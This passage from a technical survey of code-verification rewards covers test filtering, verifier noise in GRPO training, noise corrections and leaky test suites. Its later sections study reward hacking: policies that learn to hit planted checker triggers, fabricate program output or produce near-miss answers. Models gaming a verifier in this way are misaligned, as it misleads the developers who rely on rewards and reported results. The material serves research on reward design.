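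Running ten tests is so fast because most programs fail right away. On CodeContests, a ten-test filter removed 90% to 97% of candidates, so going from one test to ten slowed the process by only 8%. The filter also timed out after 3 seconds per program instead of the study's usual 30, which probably accounts for some of the gap in speed between ten tests and the full suite.

Orlanski and colleagues recommend *staged verification*, in which a fast filter removes obvious failures and the reward model ranks the remaining programs. Averaged over their experiments, this was 11.64 times as fast as running the full test suite and 8.26% less accurate. Most of the benefit came from the tests. On CodeContests, adding the 1.5B reward model after ten tests raised accuracy by 0.94 points and nearly halved the speed. On HumanEval, adding it lowered accuracy from 92.46% to 90.05%, because majority voting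 worked better on those easier problems. The reward model helped most with programs from a stronger 14B policy, raising accuracy on CodeContests from 25.83% to 28.10%.

Judging 100,000 CodeContests programs cost about $28 with the full test suite, $1.30 to $2.40 with tests followed by a reward model, and less than $0.70 with one or ten tests and majority voting.

### Which bugs did the reward model miss?

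Filters that don't run the code added little. Programs with syntax errors ranked about 97th out of 128 on average, so the reward model had already put most of them near the bottom. Programs that failed the tests ranked 65th on average, about the middle. Removing the failing programs helped because some would otherwise have ranked first.

Orlanski and colleagues looked at programs that the reward model ranked in its top 16 but that failed the first test. One example of an error is confusing Python's division operators, `//` and `/`, which differ by one character. In a search that repeatedly halves a range, `(left + right) // 2` gives a whole number such as 5, while `(left + right) / 2` can give 5.5, which is not a valid list position. The wrong operator appeared in 2.9% of all programs and 3.4% of those in the top 16, so the reward model did not penalize it.

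A similar mistake is writing `int(x/2)` instead of `x//2`. Both give the same result for positive numbers, but for −3 the first gives −1 and the second gives −2. Other patterns that the reward model failed to penalize include sorting without specifying what to sort by, and removing items from a list while looping over it, which can make the loop skip some items.

Some patterns on their list are not bugs. The two largest differences were in loops that begin `while len(x)`, which were 46 times as common in the overrated programs as in correct ones, and arithmetic on very large numbers, which was 40 times as common. In Python, `while len(x) > 0` works the same way as the more usual `while x` for an ordinary list, and whole numbers don't overflow. These patterns may be more common in programs that fail for other reasons. The division errors are better evidence that a reward model can miss a fault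 that running the program once would expose.

Different random sets of ten tests worked about equally well as filters, which suggests that most wrong programs fail many tests. But the reported false-positive rate with ten random tests was still between 51% and 60%, depending on the model that wrote the programs. Selection can tolerate this if the final ranking is good. In training, wrong programs that passed the filter would get the same reward as correct ones, so a result that favors ten tests for selection doesn't justify using only ten for training. *RLAX* (2025), which describes a large training system, also warns that sampling tests from a large suite easily produces false positives.

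### When is it worth scoring before testing?

A developer can also reverse the order, scoring every program with the reward model and then testing only the most promising. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) worked out when this saves money. Their goal is to find one program that passes the tests at the lowest total cost.

Let $c_r$ be the cost of writing and scoring a program, $c_v$ the cost of testing it, and $h$ the chance that a program with a given score will pass. The best strategy is to test a program whenever $h$ is above a threshold $\tau$, which solves

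$$c_v \, \mathbb{E}[\max(h-\tau,\,0)] = \tau\, c_r$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the programs that the policy writes. The expected total cost is $c_v/\tau$.

Suppose writing and scoring a program costs 1 unit and testing it costs 10. A fifth of programs get high scores, and half of these are correct. Of the rest, one in 40 is correct. A program is then worth testing only if its chance of being correct is above 1/3, a threshold that only the high scorers meet. Finding a correct program by testing only those costs 30 units on average, compared with 92 for testing every program. If a test run costs only 0.1 units, the threshold drops to about 1/92 and every program is worth testing. Using scores to choose which programs to test lowers the total cost only when testing is expensive compared with writing another program.

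In practice, the developer doesn't know $h$ in advance. Dughmi and colleagues' method, ADAP, gradually samples and tests more programs, starting its tests with the highest-scoring ones. On LiveCodeBench problems for which at least one sampled program was correct, it cost 5.5 times less than the cheapest fixed plan that always succeeded. Their theory assumes that programs with higher scores are never less likely to pass. GRPO needs a reward for every rollout in a group, so training can't simply leave low-scoring programs without one.

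### Is CodeScaler really ten times faster?

Zhu and colleagues report that CodeScaler is about ten times as fast as tests at selecting programs. They compared it with CURE, a method in which a language model writes new unit tests for each problem and then picks the program that passes the most. For $N$ programs and $M$ tests, the time per problem is

$$L_{\text{tests}} = N T_{\text{gen}} + M T_{\text{test-gen}} + N M T_{\text{exec}}$$

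$$L_{\text{CodeScaler}} = N T_{\text{gen}} + N T_{\text{RM}}$$

where the $T$ terms are the times needed to write one program, write one test, run one program on one test, and score one program. Both methods have to write the programs, so Zhu and colleagues left that term out of the comparison. They used eight programs and eight tests for each of 467 CodeForces problems.

| Task | CURE | CodeScaler |
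|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 979.3 s | none |
| Running programs | 516.7 s | none |
| Scoring programs | none | 146.1 s |
| Average per problem | 3.20 s | 0.31 s |

Writing the tests accounts for nearly three-quarters of the difference. If each problem already had eight tests, the average time for tests would fall to 1.11 seconds, about 3.5 times CodeScaler's. In reinforcement learning, the tests normally exist before training begins, and each is reused for every rollout on its problem.

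The remaining gap depends on the size of the test suite and the number of cores. The time spent running programs grows with $N \times M$, so 100 existing tests would take about 12 times as long as eight if every program ran on all of them, while CodeScaler's time would not change. But test runs are independent, so adding cores reduces the total running time without using any GPUs.

### Checks that never run the code

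A static check is another alternative to running tests. Ouyang and colleagues measured training time with several automatic rewards, including one based on Pylint, a tool that scores Python code out of ten for likely errors and poor style. The reward is the score divided by ten.

For two ordinary language models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, training with tests took 2.06 and 1.93 times as long as training with the fastest rewards, which check only whether the answer contains code and whether it parses. Static checks took about as long as these rewards, so replacing tests with static checks cut training time by up to half. Some of that reduction may come from shorter answers, because the choice of reward also changed how much the models wrote.

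The other two models in the study were diffusion models, which start from a block of masked tokens and fill it in over a fixed number of steps. Whichever reward the researchers used, training these models took 0.94 to 1.09 times as long as it did with the rewards that need the least computation. Generating the programs was already so slow that running them added little to the training time.

Pylint's mark doesn't depend on the task, so on the largest-number task, program 5, which returns the smallest number, could get the same mark as a correct program. The effect on accuracy varied. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 88.4% of HumanEval before training, 91.5% after training with tests and 85.4% after training with the faster static checks. Ouyang and colleagues used the fraction of tests passed as their test reward, which requires a result from every test. With an all-or-nothing reward, testing could have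 stopped at the first failure, which might have narrowed the gap in training time.

### When is running the tests the bottleneck?

A training step also includes writing the programs and updating the policy. If testing takes 10% of the step, an instant reward could shorten the step by at most 10%. It may save less, because the system can test finished programs while the policy is still writing others.

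Ma and colleagues trained a 35B policy to write programs with proofs. Each training step took about an hour. Updating the policy took just over half of that time, and generation took about a third. Calls to the proof checker overlapped with generation, so shortening the checker's time limit did not shorten the step. The system also stored verdicts and reused them when the policy submitted an identical program.

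Fixing bugs in existing software projects shows the same pattern, because the policy works as an agent that reads files and runs commands before it submits a repair. In *Dockerless* (2026), each rollout took 2,308 seconds on average, and computing the reward added between 41 and 180 seconds. The slowest reward came from a learned verifier, which took longer than running the tests. A learned reward is fast to compute when it needs only one pass through a network, but this verifier takes many steps to explore the project before judging each repair.

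Even in agent training, testing can take a substantial share of the time. *Sandman* (2026) describes a service that provides sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running programs. Its developers traced 3,734 training steps and found that running tests took 8% to 11% of step time with one test suite and 38% with two. Obtaining a sandbox for the tests took another 4.5% to 6.8% when the service created each one from scratch, and 1% to 2% when it kept some ready.

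Better scheduling and more machines can remove much of the delay without changing the reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) cut the average testing time for 1,024 programs from 1,172.4 to 416.2 seconds by computing rewards asynchronously, so that other work didn't have to wait for them. The *RLAX* system sends programs to a cloud service that runs them in parallel. Requests take less than 30 seconds on average, and the developers report no bottleneck even with large numbers of rollouts.

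Running tests is therefore most likely to be the bottleneck when the policy writes short answers quickly and each answer has a large or slow test suite. The delay grows if partial credit requires the result of every test, programs run until they time out, there are too few cores, or testing can't begin until the whole batch is written. Testing is less likely to be the bottleneck when the policy reasons at length. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* allows responses of up to 118,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, a response of that length would take 39 minutes to write, more than five times the seven minutes needed to test the whole batch.

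## What does random error in the reward do to training?

A verifier's mistakes can slow training, stop it or make the policy worse. The easiest mistakes to analyze are *random errors*, which occur independently each time a program is checked, regardless of how it is written. Test suites and reward models mostly make *repeatable errors*, giving the same program the same wrong verdict every time, and a policy can learn to exploit those. Random errors are still worth studying first because they show how much harm the error rate does without exploitation.

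### One number for a verifier's accuracy

Let $a$ be the share of wrong programs that a verifier accepts and $b$ the share of correct programs that it rejects. *Youden's J*, a measure that William Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950, is the share of correct programs accepted minus the share of wrong programs accepted:

$$J = (1-b) - a$$

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts programs at random has a J of 0, and so does one that accepts everything. If J is negative, the verifier accepts a larger share of wrong programs than of correct ones.

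Rad and colleagues worked out how J affects GRPO. Suppose a share $x$ of the policy's programs for a task are wrong, and the reward is 1 for an accepted program and 0 for a rejected one.

1. A correct program earns $1-b$ on average, and a wrong one earns $a$.
2. The mean reward over all programs is therefore $m = (1-x)(1-b) + xa$, which simplifies to $1-b-Jx$.
3. Every reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is $s = \sqrt{m(1-m)}$.
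4. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives these average advantages:

$$\text{correct: } \frac{(1-b)-m}{s} = \frac{Jx}{s} \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{a-m}{s} = -\frac{J(1-x)}{s}$$

The gap between them is

$$\frac{Jx}{s} + \frac{J(1-x)}{s} = \frac{J}{s}$$

If a policy gets a task wrong 75% of the time, and the test suite accepts 15% of wrong programs and rejects no correct ones, then J is 0.85, the mean reward is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Correct programs get an average advantage of 1.33 and wrong ones get −0.44, a gap of 1.77. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 2.31, so the errors shrink the gap by about a quarter.

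The derivation uses the mean and standard deviation over everything the policy might write. The mean and standard deviation of a real group of eight vary from one group to the next.

### Learning, drift and collapse

The gap determines how fast the share of wrong programs changes. In the simplest case, the policy can write just one correct program and one wrong one, and training adjusts a single number $z$, the log-odds of writing the wrong one. Averaged over what the policy samples, the update to $z$ is proportional to $-x(1-x)J/s$. The factor $x(1-x)$ is small when the policy nearly always writes the same program, because it then has little to compare. A small change in $z$ in turn changes $x$ by $x(1-x)$ times as much. Multiplying the two gives

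$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,x^2(1-x)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ counts training steps. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is positive, the share of wrong programs falls toward zero.
- If J is zero, there is no systematic change, only drift caused by the luck of sampling.
- If J is negative, wrong programs take over.

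Rad and colleagues find that when J is positive, noise delays the policy in reaching full accuracy but doesn't prevent it, which they summarize as "rate, not fate." As a rule of thumb, they say a J of 0.5 doubles the number of steps. The rule is approximate because noise changes $s$ as well as J.

Accepting wrong programs and rejecting correct ones also have different effects late in training. If the verifier never rejects a correct program, rewards become nearly uniform as the policy improves. Their standard deviation $s$ shrinks, and GRPO's division by $s$ gives more weight to the few remaining failures. The share of wrong programs then falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. If the verifier rejects even a few correct programs, $s$ stays above zero and the share falls in proportion to $1/t$. Reaching a 0.1% share of wrong programs takes about 3.2 times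 as many steps as reaching 1% in the first case, and ten times as many in the second.

With several kinds of correct and wrong programs, the equation gains another positive factor, which changes the speed of training but not its direction. In this fuller version, whichever correct approach was most common at the start also crowds out the others. Noise doesn't cause this, so on the largest-number task, program 2's unusual method would tend to disappear even under a perfect verifier.

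The result assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the program is correct. It also assumes that the policy writes some correct programs at the start, because at $x = 1$ the right-hand side is zero and the policy never improves. Finally, it assumes that updates are small and that there is no penalty for drifting from the reference model.

### An experiment with injected errors

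Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the test results as correct and flipped some of them at random before GRPO used them. Each run lasted two passes through the problems, or 1,410 steps, with groups of eight answers and no drift penalty. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

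| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row, but the speed of the change in the last row is surprising. Training with a verifier only slightly worse than a coin toss removed nearly all of the model's ability, although by the equation a J so close to zero should move the policy slowly. Rad and colleagues suggest that longer answers may contribute. As a policy gets worse, its answers may grow until they hit the length limit. The training software gives truncated answers a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

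The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where longer runs would end up. The experiment therefore doesn't establish "rate, not fate", the idea that noise slows training without changing its final result.

Of the two runs with a J of 0.3, the one with false positives finished 1.4 points lower, which is about eight problems. The early gap $J/s$ explains this order better than the late-training rates, which Rad and colleagues link it to. By those rates, the lenient verifier, which has no false negatives, should be faster than the strict one, which has no false positives. When 12.8% of programs are correct, the strict verifier accepts only 4% of them and the lenient one accepts 74%. The standard deviations are 0.19 and 0.44, so the gap is 1.56 with the strict verifier and 0.68 with the lenient one.

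Most of that difference disappears with groups of eight. Under the strict verifier, 73% of groups contain no accepted program and contribute nothing. Under the lenient one, only 9% of groups are unanimous and so contribute nothing. Including these groups in the average reduces the strict verifier's gap from 2.3 times the lenient one's to about 1.25 times. This calculation also assumes that all problems are equally hard, which they are not.

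If 87.2% of programs were correct instead, the results for the two verifiers would be exactly reversed. So false positives should do more harm on tasks the policy usually fails, and false negatives more on tasks it usually solves. Developers tend to care most about the tasks the policy fails, and test suites also pass the most wrong programs on those tasks.

### Can more training make up for the noise?

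With GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, known as a KL penalty, noise does change where training ends. The reward pushes the policy toward correct programs and the penalty pulls it back, so a weaker push settles at a lower accuracy. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved this for a version of the method that fully optimizes the policy at each round. If the reference model is correct a share $c_0$ of the time and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the final share $c$ satisfies

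$$c = \frac{1}{1+\frac{1-c_0}{c_0}\,e^{-J/(\beta s)}}$$

How much noise lowers final accuracy depends heavily on the penalty weight $\beta$. For a model that starts at 25% accuracy, with $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a final accuracy of 81% with a perfect verifier, 70% with the suite that accepts 15% of wrong programs, and 53% with a verifier that makes each kind of error 20% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, all three final accuracies are above 99.9%. The theorem guarantees that noise lowers final accuracy, but with a light penalty the difference may be too small to notice.

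In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a loss in practice. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics with a light KL penalty, flipping up to half of the verdicts and sampling 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per problem. More rollouts helped at every noise level but didn't recover the whole loss. By their fitted equation for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, flipping 40% of all verdicts lowers the score by about 18 points, and going from 8 rollouts to 32 recovers about seven of them.

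This is weaker evidence against "rate, not fate" than it appears. The theory concerns the number of training steps, and each of these runs made only one pass through the data, although accuracy had usually leveled off by the end. The runs also used the penalty, and each setting was run only once. Extra rollouts sometimes made up for noise. In a separate set of runs, the larger model did better with 64 rollouts and 30% of verdicts flipped than with four rollouts and no flips.

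Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, the reverse of the result on Python problems. Their fitted equations provide little support for this conclusion. For the larger model, the effects of the two kinds of error on accuracy differ by less than a point at a 30% rate, and the equation implies that either one alone would *raise* accuracy by about eight points, which probably reflects the shape of the fitted curve more than the effect of training. For the smaller model, which fails more often, a 30% rate of false positives lowers accuracy by about six points and the same rate of false negatives lowers it by about two. $J/s$ would produce this pattern, though single runs can't confirm it.

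Tolerance also varies between models for reasons other than J. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems when the rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, close to its 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were flipped on 30% of questions, even though J was still 0.4.

### Tests and a reward model on the same scale

J allows at least a rough comparison between a test suite and a reward model. The following figures are illustrative and were not measured from any particular pair.

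The test suite in the earlier example has a J of 0.85, and the original MBPP tests have a similar false-positive rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, these tests accept 15.3% of the programs that the extended tests reject, although on inspection only about half of these false positives were actually wrong.

Suppose the reward model scores a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen wrong one 87.9% of the time. This probability is the model's *AUROC*, a common measure of how well a score separates two classes. We can convert it to J by assuming that the scores of correct and wrong programs follow normal curves with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.879 then means that the average scores are 1.65 standard deviations apart. The best cut-off is halfway between them, where the model accepts 80% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.6.

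GRPO uses the raw score, however, without a cut-off. With scores a distance $d$ apart in units of their spread, the gap in average advantage becomes

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{1+x(1-x)d^2}}$$

The table compares the options when 25% of programs are correct. The last column applies the training equation to a policy that goes from 75% wrong to 10% wrong. The machine-written suite in the third row has the error rates given earlier, 16.5% for wrong programs and 22.7% for correct ones.

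| Verifier | J | Gap in average advantage | Steps needed, relative to a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Suite that accepts 15% of wrong programs | 0.85 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Machine-written suite | 0.61 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Reward model with a cut-off | 0.59 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Reward model, raw score | n/a | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Under these assumptions, using the raw score helps the reward model slightly, but the good suite still does much better. The reward model does about as well as the machine-written suite.

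This comparison is incomplete. Real scores may not follow normal curves, and an AUROC measured on one set of programs can change as the policy changes. The comparison also ignores the updates that a raw score produces when every program in a group is wrong. Most importantly, it treats both verifiers' errors as random.

### The pattern of errors matters as well as the rate

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, kept the error rate fixed and changed which verdicts were wrong together. They trained models on 374 MBPP problems with three tests each, sampling 16 rollouts per problem and rewarding each rollout with the fraction of tests it passed. Before each update, they flipped passes to failures and failures to passes in one of four patterns, choosing new flips each time a problem came up. This table shows the average percentage of tests passed on 90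 other problems at the end of training, with a flip rate of 10%.

| What the flips affect | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Every result in the group | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test, for every rollout in the group | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| One rollout, on every test | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| One test result at a time | 85.2 | 86.4 |

Flips applied to a whole group did little damage, while flips of single rollouts or single results lowered scores by two to five points. Many of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

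Plesner and colleagues studied whole-group flips in more detail, with three to six runs of Qwen3-8B at each rate. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the score stayed within one point of clean training at every rate they tried up to 20%. The intervals were wide. At 20%, the estimated loss was 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.9 to a gain of 1.8. The estimated loss grew to 2.0 points at 30% and 8.4 at 40%. At 50%, the average score fell to 35.5, and scores varied enormously between runs.

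A little algebra explains why whole-group flips are so mild. Flipping a group turns each reward $r_i$ into $1-r_i$, so the mean $m$ becomes $1-m$ while the standard deviation stays the same. The new advantage is

$$\frac{(1-r_i)-(1-m)}{s} = -\frac{r_i-m}{s} = -A_i$$

If every reward in a group flips, each advantage keeps its size but changes sign. In the largest-number group with three passes, the passing programs would go from 1.29 to −1.29 and the failing ones from −0.77 to 0.77. If all of a group's rewards flip together with probability $f$, the average advantage is $(1-2f)A_i$. With a 10% flip rate, one update in ten is reversed and the rest are correct, so the average advantage is 80% of its correct value.

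Flipping the verdict on a single rollout distorts the comparison within its group. Suppose all eight programs in a group are wrong. Reversing every verdict changes nothing, because the rewards are still identical and every advantage is still zero. But if each verdict independently has a 10% chance of flipping, at least one wrong program passes 57% of the time. If exactly one does, its advantage is 2.65, the same as a lone correct program would get. This probably explains much of the extra damage, since groups without a success are common on hard problems.

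Plesner and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of false positives and false negatives by testing 25 combinations of the two rates, but their design made this impossible. For each group, one random draw decided whether every pass became a failure, and another decided whether every failure became a pass. With an all-or-nothing reward, if only one of these changes happens, the whole group gets the same reward and the update is zero. If both happen, the advantages reverse. Swapping the two rates therefore doesn't change the training signal.

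Two features of the experiment limit what it implies about real verifiers. First, answers without a properly marked block of code always lost 0.25 points, regardless of the flips. The policy could therefore learn to format its answers even at a 50% flip rate, and some of the improvement over the untrained model may come from formatting. Second, the flips were new each time a problem came up. A wrong expected output also affects a whole group, but it does so in the same direction every time, so later encounters don't cancel it. In separate runs, Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with model judges, whose errors are not random, and the results depended strongly on the judge.

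### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the verifier errs, it seems possible to undo the damage. El Mansouri and colleagues adapted a method from learning with mislabeled data. They replace the observed reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b} = \frac{r-a}{J}$$

If a verifier makes each kind of error 20% of the time, an accepted program now earns 1.33 and a rejected one −0.33. A correct program has an 80% chance of acceptance, so it earns 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 on average. A wrong one earns 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0 on average. These averages equal the rewards a perfect verifier would give.

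Standard GRPO cancels this correction. Subtracting the group's mean removes the shift by $a$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of $J$, so each program gets the same advantage as it would without the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation in GRPO with an estimate of what it would have been without errors. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the corrected rewards do change its update.

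When the same error rates apply to every problem, the correction only multiplies all the advantages in Dr. GRPO by $1/J$. It can't identify which verdicts were wrong, and it doesn't change the ranking of any two programs. It does shift the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, much as a lighter penalty would, so the natural comparison would be a run with a lighter penalty and no correction.

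The measured gains from the correction are uneven. El Mansouri and colleagues tested it on grade-school mathematics by artificially flipping rewards. Qwen3-0.6B scored 74.3% without noise. When the verifier accepted 40% of wrong answers and rejected 50% of correct ones, the model scored 48.4% without the correction and 56.3% with it. Under lighter noise, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 59.8% to 71.0%, above the 65.7% it reached without noise. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also regularizes training, meaning it helps the model generalize. But a correction that only restored a lost signal could not beat clean training, so the clean run may have had less suitable settings.

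They also tried the correction on coding problems from APPS, with a reward model in place of tests. When its scores were converted to pass or fail, the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23% of correct ones, so J was about 0.24. The correction raised one policy's accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% and the other's from 8.6% to 8.7%.

El Mansouri and colleagues also ran standard GRPO on mathematics with the corrected rewards but the ordinary standard deviation. In theory, the correction then cancels out, so the result should match uncorrected training. With one reward model, this version scored 3.7 points lower than the uncorrected run, and with another it scored 0.8 points higher. They read the drop as a sign that the standard deviation needs correcting too. But if the two versions are mathematically the same, the differences must come mostly from chance or small numerical details.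 The gains on code are no larger, so they could have the same causes.

The error rates are hard to measure. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training problems, inserted bugs into half of the correct solutions and counted the reward model's mistakes, but inserted bugs may be easier or harder to spot than the policy's own. Estimating the correction for a weak verifier also takes far more labeled examples. By their formula, about 1,200 correct and 1,200 wrong programs are enough to estimate it to within 10%, with 95% confidence, when J is 0.85. When J is 0.24, it takes more than 15,000 of each. The corrected rewards also become very noisy, because dividing by J multiplies their variance by $1/J^2$, or about 18 in this case.

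*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proposes two corrections. One, like the method above, needs both error rates. The other needs only the false-negative rate, which is convenient for code because a developer can measure it by running known correct programs through the tests. A simple scoring rule shows why this rate can be enough. If an accepted program scores $b$, the false-negative rate, and a rejected one scores $b-1$, then correct programs average 0 and wrong ones average $-J$. Training therefore makes wrong programs less likely whatever the false-positive rate, as long as $J$ is positive. But this score is the ordinary reward minus a constant, so it has no effect in GRPO, which already removes constants by subtracting the group's mean.

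Rescaling also doesn't fix a test suite that makes the same errors every time. On the largest-number task, the three-test suite always accepts the incorrect program 3, so program 3 still gets the same reward as the correct programs 1 and 2 after any of these corrections.

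## What happens when the policy can learn to trigger the verifier's errors?

Random errors tend to cancel out, because a wrong program that passes once will probably fail the next time. But when a false positive is repeatable, as when the three-test suite accepts program 3, the policy can earn more reward by making the same mistake more often.

Training can make an unchanged verifier less accurate, because the reward encourages the policy to trigger the verifier's errors. Suppose a verifier accepts any program that contains a certain comment and makes no other errors. If 2% of the policy's wrong programs contain the comment at the start, the verifier accepts 2% of them. If the policy then learns to add the comment to every program, the verifier accepts all its wrong programs.

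### Planted errors in an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a checker and studied how policies responded to them. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 instead of code because a computer can check a sum exactly. They trained each policy for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, having it write four answers to each sum. The table shows the percentage of new sums that each policy then solved on the first attempt.

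| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
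| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors usually lowered scores by a few points, though OLMo3-7B lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The repeatable false negative did almost no harm, because the policies stopped using the formatting mark that triggered it. In a more extreme version, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and after a delay its accuracy improved as usual.

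Repeatable false positives did much more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, nearly all of the policies' wrong answers were soon near misses. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so the rewards provided little training signal and accuracy leveled off.

With the trigger word "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word and then do the arithmetic as before, so its accuracy leveled off. With "python", it learned to write Python-like code and make up the output. For the sum above, one such answer was −33.0534 instead of 79.637. This habit replaced the policy's ability to do arithmetic, and its accuracy collapsed. Repeat runs with three random seeds gave the same pattern, as did runs with a 32B model.

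### Why does one trigger stall training and another destroy it?

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what usually accompanies the trigger. They define a trigger's *conditional advantage* as

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that answer $y$ would get from a perfect checker. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group.

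They trained 51 more policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The phrase "to the result" appeared in 12.1% of the untrained model's answers and had a conditional advantage of 0.27, since people and models use it when they add numbers step by step. With this trigger, accuracy leveled off at 68%. The phrase "reason step by" was about as common but had a conditional advantage of −0.13. With that trigger, the policy learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 2%.

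Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage did little harm. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.14. The policy stopped using it and still reached 89%.

Egashira and colleagues also made the triggers less reliable. When "python" earned a false positive only 80% of the time, training slowed down but no longer collapsed completely. When it did so only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training was nearly as good as with a perfect checker. Conditional advantage depends on the true verdicts and not on how often the checker errs, so it can't have been too low for the policy to exploit the trigger, which is how Gupta and Joshi explain this result.

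A simpler explanation is that the trigger has to earn more reward than answering without it. Suppose answers containing "python" are always wrong. Their average reward is then the chance that the trigger works, and the average reward of other answers is the share that are correct. The table shows the difference between these two averages.

| How often the trigger works | Trigger's edge when 20% of other answers are correct | Trigger's edge when 90% are correct |
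|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 80% of the time | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 50% of the time | 0.3 | −0.4 |

A trigger that always works earns more reward on average than honest answers, however good they become, but one that works half the time earns less once more than half of the other answers are correct. The 80% run with Qwen fits this account well, since accuracy at first fell as it had in the collapsed run, then began to recover after about 100 steps.

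Given these results, a verifier's error rate before training is a poor guide to how training will turn out. In another experiment, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the policies ended up worse than when it accepted both kinds, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate. The outcome also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger that ruined the other models had no effect on it.

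### Training on a leaky test suite

A researcher had created those errors and put them where a policy could find them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports an experiment on errors that already existed in a widely used set of tests. The experiment was preregistered, meaning the researcher chose the main measurements and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with groups of eight programs. In five runs, a program earned its reward by passing the original MBPP tests, about three per task. In five otherwise identical runs, it had to pass the extra tests from EvalPlus instead, about 105 per task.

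The policies trained with the original tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but this did not reflect greater ability, since they did no better on new tasks. The researcher scored both sets of policies with the extra tests on 292 held-out tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. The policies trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points lower to 0.74 points higher. That whole interval is within the preregistered limit of 1.5 points for a harmless difference.

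So the weak tests inflated the training reward without measurably reducing what the policy learned. But training raised the pass rate on the held-out tasks by only about two points with either set of tests, and a loss of 0.7 points, about a third of that gain, is still consistent with the data.

Of the 2,821 programs recorded as false positives because they passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, the researcher confirmed only 47.6% as wrong. The rest had failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

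### Why didn't the false positives spread?

False positives made up about the same share of rewarded programs throughout training, averaging 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. That share should have grown if the policy had been learning to exploit the original tests. The wrong programs also didn't converge on one trick. On the task with the largest persistent group of confirmed wrong programs, all 55 were different.

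Most of the mistakes that the weak tests let through existed before training rather than being learned during it. The researcher sampled new programs from three untrained models and kept the false positives, which passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On nine of the 11 persistent errors the researcher looked at, the untrained models' false positives gave the same wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did.

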